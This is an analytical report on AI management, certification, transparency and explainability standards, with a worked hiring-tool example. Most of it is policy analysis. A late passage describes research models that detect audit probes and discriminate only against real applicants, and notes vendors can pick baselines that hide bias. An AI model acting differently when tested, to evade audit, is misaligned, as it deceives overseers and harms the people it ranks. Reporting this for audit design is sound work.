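ISO/IEC 38507, published in April 2022, gives guidance to governing bodies, such as boards of directors. In 42001's terms, top management directs the organisation, while the governing body is accountable for how it performs and whether it meets its obligations. For the hiring tool, the vendor's managers decide how to test it, and the board should decide how much risk the firm will take and whether to sell such a tool at all. Sankaran (2025), in *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*, credited 38507 with clarifying who oversees AI, but noted that following it is voluntary, which matters more where regulation is weak.

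ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains how to do the impact assessment that 42001 requires. It covers when to assess a system, whom to involve and what to record about the data, the model, the setting and the likely benefits and harms. It too is guidance, so the vendor can obtain a certificate without using it. The vendor can also keep the result to itself, because under 42001 a firm may share an assessment "where appropriate" with the interested parties it chooses.

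### From accreditation body to certificate

In January 2026 the British accreditation body, UKAS, accredited the British Standards Institution, BSI, as a certifier for 42001, according to the think tank CEPA. BSI also holds accreditation from ANAB in the United States and RvA in the Netherlands. DQS, another certifier, said its ANAB accreditation confirms that it meets criteria for competence, impartiality and consistent auditing. Buyers can look up accredited certificates in CertSearch, a public database run by the international association of accreditation bodies, IAF (2025). BSI is also the national body that votes for the United Kingdom in SC 42, so it helps write the standard and sells audits against it.

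ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for certifiers (ISO, 2025). A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits. Each auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. The audit team must know the legal obligations that apply to AI and be able to trace signs of serious harm to affected people back to the part of the management system that failed. The team must also know impact assessment, including the guidance in ISO/IEC 42005, so that guidance may influence audits even though no client has to follow it.

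SC 42 agreed to put the proposal for rules on certifying AI management systems to a vote in October 2022, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. The rules appeared more than 18 months after 42001, and until then certifiers relied on general rules for auditing management systems. Experience in auditing AI management is still scarce. Until the end of 2027, an audit team leader can substitute three information security audits for the required three AI management audits.

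Under ISO/IEC 42006, the client also reports before the audit what it cannot show the auditors, which may include source code and raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without this material. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. A firm can therefore be certified for managing an opaque system without showing the auditor its code.

The certificate identifies the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. It attests only that a certifier found that the firm's management system, within a stated scope, meets 42001, not that the hiring tool is accurate or fair.

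Companies are less careful when they advertise their certificates. G-P (2026), which sells AI-driven hiring services, announced its certificate as "Setting the Global Standard for Trust and Ethical AI". Aventra Group, a Malaysian firm that sells workforce-management software, promised in its press release *Among the Giants* (2026) that clients could "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that usually take months. An employer that skipped such a review would learn little about how the software treats applicants. If the employer were itself certified, it might also struggle to show an auditor how it checks its suppliers.

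### Developer, vendor and employer

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, distinguishes providers, which supply a model, from integrators, which build products on it, and deployers, which use the products. In the hiring example, these are the developer, the vendor and the employer. Suppose all three hold certificates and have included the relevant controls.

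The developer assesses the foreseeable effects of its model and decides what documentation its customers need. Annex B recommends telling them the limits of the model's valid uses. The developer has never seen the job advertisement, so it will assess hiring only in general terms.

The vendor checks that the model fits its own approach to responsible AI, tests the tool, keeps logs and gives employers the information they need. Annex B recommends that the vendor require the developer to correct the model if it performs badly, but a small vendor has little power to require this of one of the largest AI companies.

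The employer ensures that recruiters use the tool as described in its documentation. The guidance suggests that the employer consider whether automated decisions are appropriate at all, and whether human reviewers should have the authority to override them.

Each firm must also divide responsibilities with its suppliers and customers. But Annex B lets a supplier treat a risk by informing the customer, who can then deal with it. For example, the developer might warn the vendor that the model ranks people with unusual careers too low. The vendor might repeat the warning in its manual, and the employer might file the manual while its recruiter keeps reading only the top thirty applications. All three firms could then show an auditor a document, even though none of them had changed the ranking. Each audit covers one firm's management system, so no auditor has to follow the problem from the model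 to the applicant.

Updates can cause a similar problem. If the developer replaces the model without notice, the vendor must repeat its risk assessment, because that duty applies when significant changes "are proposed or occur". The duty to repeat the impact assessment mentions only planned intervals and proposed changes, so the vendor could wait until the next scheduled date to reassess the effects on applicants.

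The applicant gets little directly. The control on information covers users of the system, and the user here is the recruiter. Annex A includes a channel for reporting adverse impacts, but the applicant would first have to know that software did the ranking. The paper trail may be the most useful result. If a court or regulator obtained the vendor's files, the impact assessment and the manager's approval would show who knew about the unequal pass rates and accepted them. These records improve accountability, provided that somebody else enforces it.

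### Who holds certificates

No official body publishes a worldwide count of certified organisations. NovelVista, a training company, cited industry estimates of about 350 by mid-2026, and Aventra Group put the number at fewer than 400 in October. Both have an interest in making the certificate look valuable, and their figures may miss holders that do not advertise. The order of magnitude is plausible, since BSI (2026) also described the number as small in April.

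The older standards are far more common. Global STD's *Infografia ISO Survey 2024 EN* (2025) lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 on quality management, 676,232 for ISO 14001 on environmental management and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. Even the ISO/IEC 27001 figure is about 240 times the highest estimate for 42001.

Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025, six months before the rules for certifiers appeared. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* lists UiPath, which sells automation software, and Changi Airport among the later holders. Explore Agentic's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* adds Amazon's cloud business AWS, the consultancy BCG and the security firm CrowdStrike. It also notes that IBM's certificate covers only its Granite models. A buyer of another IBM product could easily miss that, so the scope is the first thing to read on a certificate.

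### Evidence from older management standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of its effects. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies published between 2022 and early 2026. They found that researchers had mostly argued for accountability mechanisms without measuring them, and they found no shared measures of how well oversight or redress works. The older management standards have a longer record.

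Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001 with matched companies that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Adoption was therefore associated with more than extra paperwork, though most of the gains were commercial. Matching cannot rule out that better-run companies were more likely to adopt the standard.

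The results for ISO 14001 are more relevant, because that standard also lets the firm set its own targets and aims to protect people outside the firm. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, using a statistical model intended to correct for the facilities' choice to join. They found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with the law. A standard that sets no emission limits can therefore still affect what happens outside the factory. But the government had already set limits and inspectors recorded violations, so managers had a target and researchers had something to measure. Few hiring tools are subject to similar limits and inspections.

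Research on ISO/IEC 27001, the standard most closely related to 42001, provides less evidence about outcomes. Much of it measures profits or share prices, partly because firms often conceal security breaches or never notice them. A biased ranking produced by an AI system is at least as hard for outsiders to detect as a breach.

There is also good evidence on who should pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. This reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, and the plants in that group polluted less. The audits measured pollution, not management,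 but a company seeking a 42001 certificate also chooses and pays its certifier. The ban on consulting in 42006 removes a different conflict of interest and leaves this one in place.

### Process and results

Critics object that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a process and not its results, and the standard's text supports this objection. In an example in Annex B, a firm chooses both the measure, an F1 score that combines two kinds of error, and the value its system should reach. A vendor can do all this carefully, obtain its certificate and still sell a tool that treats two groups of applicants very differently.

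Defenders reply that auditors can check processes across all kinds of system, because every system should have a test plan and a responsible manager, whatever measure of performance fits it. Process requirements also suit changing systems better, because a duty to retest still applies after an update makes the last test result outdated.

The reply justifies SC 42's decision to write this kind of standard, but it does not give employers a good reason to treat the certificate as evidence that a tool is fair. The ISO 14001 study suggests that management standards can help when somebody else has set a limit. The introduction to 42006 leaves room for this combination by allowing a certifier to use a 42001 certificate as one part of a scheme for certifying AI products. A scheme for hiring tools could set a minimum ratio between the pass rates of two groups, and the management system would help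 ensure that the vendor tests every new version against that minimum.

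## Transparency: ISO/IEC 12792 and IEEE 7001

A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has to plan what it will tell customers and others about its AI systems, but it largely decides what that information contains. Two other standards deal with the content. IEEE 7001, completed in 2021, defines levels of transparency that an assessor can check. ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy, an organised list of the information a firm might disclose. Both are meant to fit every kind of AI system.

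### Graded levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that also publishes standards, including those behind Wi-Fi. It is separate from ISO and IEC, and individual experts or companies, rather than national bodies, vote on its standards. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, IEEE 7001 grew out of an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems that began in 2016. The published standard, Winfield, Watson and colleagues' *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), is 52 pages long. Winfield, Booth and colleagues had described the draft in *IEEE P7001* (2021). All thirteen of that paper's authors also helped write the standard, so it gives the drafters' own view of their choices.

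IEEE 7001 covers any system that can make its own decisions in response to data, with varying degrees of human involvement. Its drafters mention loan recommendation software, so a tool that ranks job applicants is also in scope. They define transparency as a transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behavior, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. SC 42's definition is looser, requiring only that appropriate information reach the relevant people.

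Transparency, unlike temperature, has no unit of measurement, so IEEE 7001 defines it through features that a system either has or lacks. For example, an assessor can check whether a system gives accident investigators a detailed timeline of events. The standard uses such features to define a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable) for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

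Winfield and colleagues gave shortened versions of two of the draft scales, worded for robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
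| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can offer the simulation without the manual.

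The other three groups have their own requirements. For the public, level 1 requires the system to identify itself as a machine at the start of any interaction, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers first get a technical specification and evidence of how the maker tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code, everything needed to repeat the tests and, for systems that learn, details of the training data. Lawyers and expert witnesses get evidence about the company, beginning with a quality management certificate such as ISO 9001. Level 2 adds an ethical risk assessment, level 3 adds ethical governance processes and level 4 adds complete audit trails.

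The drafters made IEEE 7001 hard enough that a good product of 2021 would not score well. Level 1 covers what a well-designed system already had or could easily add, but some higher levels depended on unfinished research. For example, the drafters considered the "why" and "what if" functions beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made it easy to build software that answers such questions in fluent English. The harder task now is meeting the definition's requirement of honesty, because a fluent answer may not describe what actually produced the system's output. ISO/IEC TS 6254, the standard on explainability, addresses that problem more directly.

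### How a system complies with IEEE 7001

An assessor goes through the five groups and records the level reached for each, with the evidence. Winfield and colleagues tried this on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras, a chatbot and an internet connection. It reached level 2 for four groups because it had an online visual guide for families, a safety certificate, a data log and an ethical risk assessment. It reached only level 1 for the public, by announcing itself as a robot when it wakes up. The bear originally had no data log, which, according to an earlier risk assessment, would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. Winfield and colleagues assumed that the maker had since added one.

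A firm can also set transparency levels before it designs a product. In the paper's second example, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals decides that users don't need the "why" and "what if" functions, because the machine has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. The firm has to write that reason down. This requirement is useful because a vendor of hiring software would find it harder to justify not letting a recruiter ask about a ranking.

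But the minimum for compliance is very low. In the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so the vendor could comply by giving recruiters a manual. The drafters warned that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading and said a firm should report its level for every group. They let each firm choose its target levels, guided by an ethical risk assessment. As with ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can check whether the vendor reached its target, but the standard doesn't set that target.

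One advantage of the low minimum is that it gives vendors of opaque systems a reason to take part. Winfield and colleagues argued that assessing a system that learns is worthwhile even if the result is poor, because the assessment exposes gaps in transparency. An employer who sees level 2 for users and level 0 for investigators knows that nobody will be able to reconstruct a disputed ranking, but the employer can see this only if the vendor publishes the level 0 score.

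### The taxonomy in ISO/IEC 12792

SC 42's working group on trustworthiness wrote ISO/IEC 12792 with JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The standard arranges the information in four parts, which a firm can use together or separately (ISO/IEC, 2025).

| Part | Some of the headings | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environment | How the tool changes recruiters' work |
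| System | Intended purposes, limitations, precluded uses, logging, testing | A warning not to use the tool for jobs it was never tested on |
| Model | Type of technology, features taken from the input, computing costs | Which language model the tool uses and what it receives from each application |
| Dataset | Origin, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance | Where the vendor got its test applications |

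Documentation under ISO/IEC 12792 is modular, which suits systems built by several firms. Suppose a vendor builds a hiring tool on another developer's language model. The developer documents the model, including the uses it recommends and those it rules out. The vendor documents the tool and refers to the developer's account of the model, but can leave out advice on uses unrelated to hiring. If the vendor has trained a second model, say to extract dates from CVs, it documents that one separately. When the developer replaces the language model, the vendor can see which part of its documentation is out of date. IEEE 7001 covers how the parts of a system interact, but its sample levels do not show how documents from several firms should fit together.

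The ISO/IEC 12792 taxonomy is also much more detailed than IEEE 7001 about data. It has separate headings for a dataset's preparation, biases and maintainers. An employer could copy these headings into a contract and require the vendor to answer under each. Without such a contract, the vendor faces little penalty for leaving one blank.

### Why SC 42 chose a taxonomy

SC 42 never seems to have planned a general duty for providers to disclose information. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the proposal was already called a "transparency taxonomy" when the committee agreed in October 2021 to put the project to a vote.

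The published text gives several reasons why not all of the information suits every case. Some headings do not apply to some systems. The language variety in a dataset may be irrelevant to a system that inspects photographs, and a new type of system may have no alternative to compare it with. In other cases a firm has the information, but disclosing it may be inappropriate. The source code may be proprietary, a contract may forbid naming a dataset's funder, and publishing data labellers' pay may invade their privacy. A firm can also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each disclosure and set the level of transparency for its own use case.

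These are good reasons not to require every firm to disclose everything, but weaker reasons to impose no duty at all. The committee could have required firms to justify each omission from the list, as ISO/IEC 42001 does for its controls. Such a duty would probably have been harder to agree on, because national bodies from countries with different trade secret laws would have had to settle which justifications to accept, and many of the experts involved work for firms that would have had to disclose.

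The drafting history suggests that someone wanted the standard to address limits on disclosure. The enquiry draft, which ISO/IEC (2024) put to a vote from 23 April to 16 July 2024, lists no clause on constraints in its table of contents. The final draft, dated 19 May 2025, includes one (ISO/IEC, 2025), probably because of comments from national bodies during the vote. It also adds a clause on the objectives of transparency, so the changes were not only about limiting disclosure.

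A shared vocabulary is still useful. The stated aims of ISO/IEC 12792 include helping people from different backgrounds understand each other and providing a basis for later standards for particular technologies, industries or regions. A committee setting requirements for hiring software, for example, could take the headings it needed and make them mandatory. IEEE similarly calls 7001 an "umbrella" standard from which others might develop for fields such as medicine or autonomous vehicles.

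### What each person in the hiring case receives

The two standards are easiest to compare if we generously assume that the vendor reaches level 3 for users and investigators and level 1 for the public, as the draft describes those levels. We also assume that all three firms complete every relevant heading in ISO/IEC 12792 and share the results with the people who need them.

| Recipient | Under IEEE 7001 | Under ISO/IEC 12792 | Supplied by neither |
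|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant in 140th place | Perhaps a notice that software is involved | A general account of the tool's purpose, limits and data | The reason for the ranking and a way to contest it |
| Employer | A manual and answers to "why" questions | Intended and precluded uses, known limitations, test results | A limit on unequal treatment of groups |
| Investigator | A time-stamped log of inputs, outputs and main decisions | A description of the model, the data and what the tool logs | Proof of what caused the ranking |

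The applicant does worst, mainly because of how IEEE 7001 divides people into groups. The recruiter is the hiring tool's user and so gets the manual and the "why" function. The applicant belongs, if anywhere, with the general public and bystanders. The first level for that group requires the system to identify itself at the start of an interaction, which works well for a chatbot or a talking toy bear. But the applicant uploads a CV to the employer's website and never deals with the ranking tool directly, so the vendor could argue that no interaction took place, or that the employer was responsible for the notice.

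The statement of purpose in IEEE 7001 gives an example much like this applicant's case, in which credit-scoring software makes an incorrect recommendation that causes a person's loan application to be rejected. According to the statement, finding out what went wrong can be extremely difficult or impossible without transparency. The transparency levels for investigators and lawyers would help most, so the borrower or job applicant benefits after somebody opens an investigation or files a lawsuit.

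ISO/IEC 12792 has headings for social effects and for the needs of consumers and workers, so the vendor has an obvious place to write something for applicants. Nothing in the list guarantees that applicants will see it. If they do, they may learn from a general account that the tool considers gaps in employment, which could be enough to prompt a complaint, but they can't learn from it whether a gap kept them out of the top thirty.

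The employer gets far more information, starting with the tool's limits, which it can read about before buying. The taxonomy's introduction lists informing that decision as one purpose of transparency. Under IEEE 7001, the recruiter can also ask about individual rankings. Neither standard sets acceptable pass rates or prevents the employer from using a tool whose documentation accurately reports a ratio of 0.76.

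Documentation that follows the ISO/IEC 12792 taxonomy would identify the model and describe what the tool logs, and a system at level 3 of IEEE 7001 would have the log itself. The investigator needs both to establish which version ranked the applicant and what input it received.

### Readers, secrets and understanding

Different readers need different information, so a vendor that sends everyone the same file informs few of them, even if it discloses a great deal. IEEE 7001 therefore gives each group of readers its own transparency scale. ISO/IEC 12792 describes the roles and goals of different readers but leaves the vendor to choose what each one gets.

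Winfield and colleagues found it hard to predict what people even within one group would want the information for, and therefore what to require. They also disagreed over whether a raw log was enough. A log is hard to read, but an explanation generated by the system is an interpretation and may contain errors or biases. An investigator should probably have both, and treat the explanation as a lead to check against the log.

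Besides exposing trade secrets, disclosure can invade people's privacy. An explanation that compares the applicant in 140th place with the one in 139th reveals something about a second person. The drafters of 7001 noticed that the teddy bear's explanations might also reveal personal information about its child owner. They added that secrecy is often a first line of defence in security. The law firm Mishcon de Reya repeats the warning about security risks in its guide to British AI principles, *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*.

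IEEE 7001 handles most of these conflicts better because it lets disclosure vary by audience. A certifier can receive the source code, while the public receives a notice and the recruiter a manual. The constraints clause in ISO/IEC 12792 is less helpful here. It gives the example that releasing source code is not appropriate when the code is proprietary, which is reasonable for the general public, but a vendor could also quote it to an investigator.

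The most serious difficulty remains even if every firm is open and every reader gets the right document. The vendor could complete the whole taxonomy, including the hardware that trained the model and the settings its engineers chose, and still be unable to say why the applicant came 140th. Winfield and colleagues raised this as an unsolved question about deep neural networks, the kind of program that underlies language models. They asked whether a system is still transparent when people can examine every component but cannot understand the resulting behaviour. Their definition suggests that it isn't, because the information has to be meaningful to the recipient. Their test is more lenient, because an assessor only has to find that the required feature is present.

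A stricter test would measure whether the manual helps readers predict what the tool will do. An assessor could give twenty recruiters the manual, show them ten new applications and ask which ones the tool will rank highly. If they do no better than people who have not read the manual, it has failed, however complete it is. None of the sample levels includes such a test. Running one would take more work than checking that a manual exists, and somebody would have to negotiate the pass mark.

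Another reason to test readers is that explanations can make people overconfident in a model, as research cited by Winfield and colleagues found. A recruiter who can ask the hiring tool for a reason may stop carefully reading the applications below thirtieth place, because each low ranking comes with a plausible explanation. A low-ranked applicant would then be worse off than at level 1, even though the vendor had reached level 3.

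### What developers disclose

The vendor's documentation depends on the developer's. If the developer keeps its training data secret, the vendor has nothing to cite under the taxonomy's headings on the data's origin and biases. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best-known measure of how much developers publish. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them.

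The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition added indicators on subjects such as data acquisition and monitoring, and it scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The averages therefore do not show that the same companies published a third less about the same things. Comparisons between companies within one edition are more reliable, because the researchers applied the same indicators to every company. IBM's score of 95 is evidence against the idea that commercial secrecy makes most disclosure impossible,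 though IBM sells mainly to businesses and may gain more from openness than a company with a popular chatbot.

The index has the same limitation as the two standards. It gives credit for publishing information, so a company could earn a high score with a model whose individual outputs nobody can explain. It does show which items companies are likely to leave blank on a voluntary list. These include the data behind the model and its effects on people, which someone investigating a biased ranking would want to examine early.

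### Evidence that anyone uses the standards

IEEE (2022) offers IEEE 7001 as a free download through a public-access programme. ISO/IEC (2025) sells the 45-page ISO/IEC 12792 for 181 Swiss francs. A small vendor can afford that, but an applicant who wants to know what the vendor could have disclosed is unlikely to pay it.

There is little evidence that 7001 is being used, even though it has been available since March 2022. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has an entry for it that invites users to submit examples but lists none. This is weak evidence, because a firm can use a standard without telling the OECD. The clearest documented use is in a laboratory experiment. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, which presents a dataset on how people react to robots, used 7001 to design the transparent version of its experiment.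 Participants in that version received more and better information during the interaction, supported by gestures and signs. The standard served as a source of design ideas there, not as a way to assess a commercial product.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for planning AI audits, lists IEEE 7001 among the standards an auditor can assess conformity against. IEEE also runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd, whose subjects include transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. The IEEE Standards Association says 7001 complements the wider effort that produced the programme. A buyer would still need to ask which level was reached for each group, because a general mark of ethical AI does not show this.

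ISO/IEC 12792 is too new to judge fairly. CEN adopted it without changes in November 2025, and the standards bodies of 34 countries had until May 2026 to do the same. Adoption makes it a national standard in those countries but does not require firms to disclose anything.

The hiring vendor will have stronger duties under European law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies software that screens CVs and ranks candidates as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which imposes transparency requirements on such systems. A separate draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers those requirements, along with logging and human oversight. The vendor could use the headings of ISO/IEC 12792 to organise its answers, but the law and the European standard will determine which answers it must give.

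## Explaining outputs: ISO/IEC TS 6254

A vendor can fill in every heading of ISO/IEC 12792 without telling the applicant why they ranked 140th. SC 42 took up that question in ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for a system's behaviour. Under this definition, the hiring tool can be explainable to its developer but not to the applicant.

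People want explanations for different purposes. A developer wants to find and fix faults. A user wants to know how far to rely on an output. In one of the document's examples, a judge asks whether a bail risk score is reliable in a particular case. A provider may need to prove that it obeys the law. The document also has a clause on "AI subjects", a group that includes the applicant, but that clause shares one page with the clauses on platform providers, data providers, auditors, regulators and several others.

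### Rationales and justifications

ISO/IEC distinguishes two kinds of reason that an explanation can express. A rationale identifies something that affected the decision. A justification is information that would be enough to make that decision, whether or not it played any part.

Suppose the tool marked the applicant down for a gap in employment, but the vendor says the applicant lacks a certificate mentioned in the advertisement. This could count as an explanation even if the tool ignored certificates, because the missing certificate might be enough to justify a low ranking. The document also accepts that an explanation for end users can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is sensible, because a faithful account in terms of billions of parameters would be useless to end users. But someone who wants to contest a ranking needs the rationale,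 and an auditor who checks only that the vendor gives "explanations" could accept a justification instead.

### Four classes of method

The document sorts methods by how they produce an explanation.

| Class | How it works | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Study outputs across many cases, or remove a part and see what changes | Compare the scores of applications with and without a gap |
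| Post hoc methods | Analyse a finished model | Estimate how much the gap lowered this applicant's score |
| Inherently interpretable components | Build the system from parts that people can read | Use a points formula for degrees and experience |
| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Design the system to use or produce extra information | Have the model write its reasons next to the score |

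An explanation can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering how the model generally works. The applicant wants a local one, while an employer choosing between products probably wants a global one. Explanations also differ in the expertise they assume, their completeness, their depth and their form, such as numbers, pictures, text or examples. Some explanation methods work only on certain kinds of model or need access to the model's internals.

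Access often determines what a vendor can do. ISO/IEC separates two meanings of "black box". In a closed box, outsiders can obtain only the outputs. In an opaque box, people could not understand the decision process even if they looked inside. The rented language model is opaque to both the vendor and its developer, but closed only to the vendor. A contract could give the vendor access to the model's internals, but they would still be as opaque to the vendor as they are to the developer.

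### Why it demands no explanations

The document's scope covers descriptions of methods and guidance on when they apply, but it does not require anyone to explain anything. The introduction suggests that this is because researchers are still exploring methods and do not agree on how "explainability" differs from "interpretability". The document type alone does not account for the lack of requirements, since a technical specification may contain them. The type was also not a fallback after a failed vote, because BSI's original proposal, *ISO/IEC NP TS 6254*, was already for a technical specification.

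The drafters also became more cautious. The proposal was for "recommendations", but the scope in AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254* (2024) offers only guidance, as does the published one. The stated goal of explainability also changed, from improving the trustworthiness of AI systems to evaluating it. The new wording is more accurate, since a good explanation of a bad hiring tool may reveal its faults without making it more trustworthy.

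The reader has to choose the method, the audience and how accurate the explanation must be. An annex covers concerns and limitations. Its headings in the March 2025 draft include confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion, so the drafters knew that explanations can mislead.

### A feature attribution, step by step

Feature attribution is one of the best-known post hoc approaches. It takes the difference between one output and the output for a reference case, the baseline, and divides it among the inputs, or features. A common rule for dividing it is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share a joint payoff among the players of a game. The SHAP family of methods applies this rule to AI models.

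Suppose the hiring tool uses only three features: years of relevant experience, whether the applicant has a degree (1 or 0) and whether they have a gap in employment (1 or 0). Its formula is:

score = 20 + 6 × experience + 10 × degree − 4 × experience × gap

A year of experience is therefore worth six points, or two points for someone with a gap. The applicant in 140th place has four years' experience, a degree and a gap, which gives 20 + 24 + 10 − 16 = 38. The typical applicant, with two years' experience, no degree and no gap, scores 32. With the typical applicant as the baseline, the method has to divide a difference of six points.

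It starts with the typical applicant and swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, recording how the score changes each time. The changes depend on the order, and there are six possible orders. Swapping in experience first raises the score from 32 to 44, but if the gap has already been swapped in, the same two extra years add only four points.

| Order of the swaps | Experience | Degree | Gap |
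|---|---|---|---|
| Experience, degree, gap | +12 | +10 | −16 |
| Experience, gap, degree | +12 | +10 | −16 |
| Degree, experience, gap | +12 | +10 | −16 |
| Degree, gap, experience | +4 | +10 | −8 |
| Gap, experience, degree | +4 | +10 | −8 |
| Gap, degree, experience | +4 | +10 | −8 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +8 | +10 | −12 |

For n features, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

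Here S is a set of features already swapped, v(S) is the score at that point, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, outline Shapley's proof that no other rule meets four conditions. Two of these conditions are that the contributions add up to the whole difference and that a feature which never affects the score gets zero.

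The applicant would learn that the degree and the experience helped and that the gap lowered the score by 12 points. But they probably care more about why they missed the shortlist than about how they compare with a typical applicant. A better baseline would therefore be the person in 30th place, who has eleven years' experience, a degree and also a gap, and scores 52.

| Baseline | Experience | Degree | Gap | Total difference |
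|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant, score 32 | +8 | +10 | −12 | +6 |
| Applicant in 30th place, score 52 | −14 | 0 | 0 | −14 |

Experience was a strength in the first explanation but is now the only weakness. The gap no longer appears because the applicant and the person used as the baseline both have one. The model and the applicant haven't changed, and the arithmetic is correct in both explanations. Yet without the gap, this applicant would have scored 54 and reached the shortlist. A vendor that expected complaints about gaps, which parents and people who have been ill often have, could choose the second baseline without saying anything false.

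There may be no neutral baseline for a standard to prescribe, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls neutral reference points rare in tabular data. Practitioners often average over many baselines, such as all three hundred applicants. The result then depends less on any one applicant, but someone still has to choose the group.

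Real tools also use more features, which makes the calculation harder. Three features require eight evaluations of the model, while twenty require more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond twenty. A written application has hundreds of words, so software has to sample some combinations and estimate the rest.

### Disagreement and manipulation

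Practitioners have known about conflicting explanations for years. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% had encountered the problem in their daily work. They also compared six explanation methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means both methods rank the features in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

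Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement is not a failure, because the methods are used to answer different questions, as are the two baselines. Conflicting results are evidence against a method only if both methods used the same output, features and baseline. The argument is sound, but it is little help to the applicant, who receives one list of reasons and isn't told that another was available.

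Earlier research found that SHAP's results shift when someone recodes a feature, for example by grouping years of experience into bands. LIME, a rival method, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input, and its results vary with the copies it draws. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures both effects together, using 3,240 SHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations. The paper raises the concern that people reading an explanation cannot tell a meaningful difference from an artefact.

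Explanations also depend on the type of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, the rank correlation between their SHAP explanations was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often differed between decision trees and linear formulas. Some divergence is unsurprising, because the models had to agree only on yes-or-no decisions, and two quite different scoring formulas can produce the same decisions. It is still a problem for auditors, because a vendor could choose whichever of two equally accurate models has the more favourable explanations.

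A dishonest vendor could go further and build a model whose discrimination SHAP and LIME would miss. Both methods test a model on artificial cases, such as an applicant with one person's age and another's thirty years of experience. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that detected such cases. The models discriminated against real people but not when the input looked artificial, so the explanations showed no discrimination. An auditor can limit the tests to realistic cases, but Sarpong and Commey point out that this takes a second model to generate them, and somebody has to check that model too.

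Explanations can also be worse for one group than another. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compares the quality of six methods' explanations for men and women. Every method, including SHAP and LIME, had significant gaps in about half or more of the combinations of model, dataset and quality measure. A system could therefore meet a clause that set a minimum average quality even if its explanations for women were poor.

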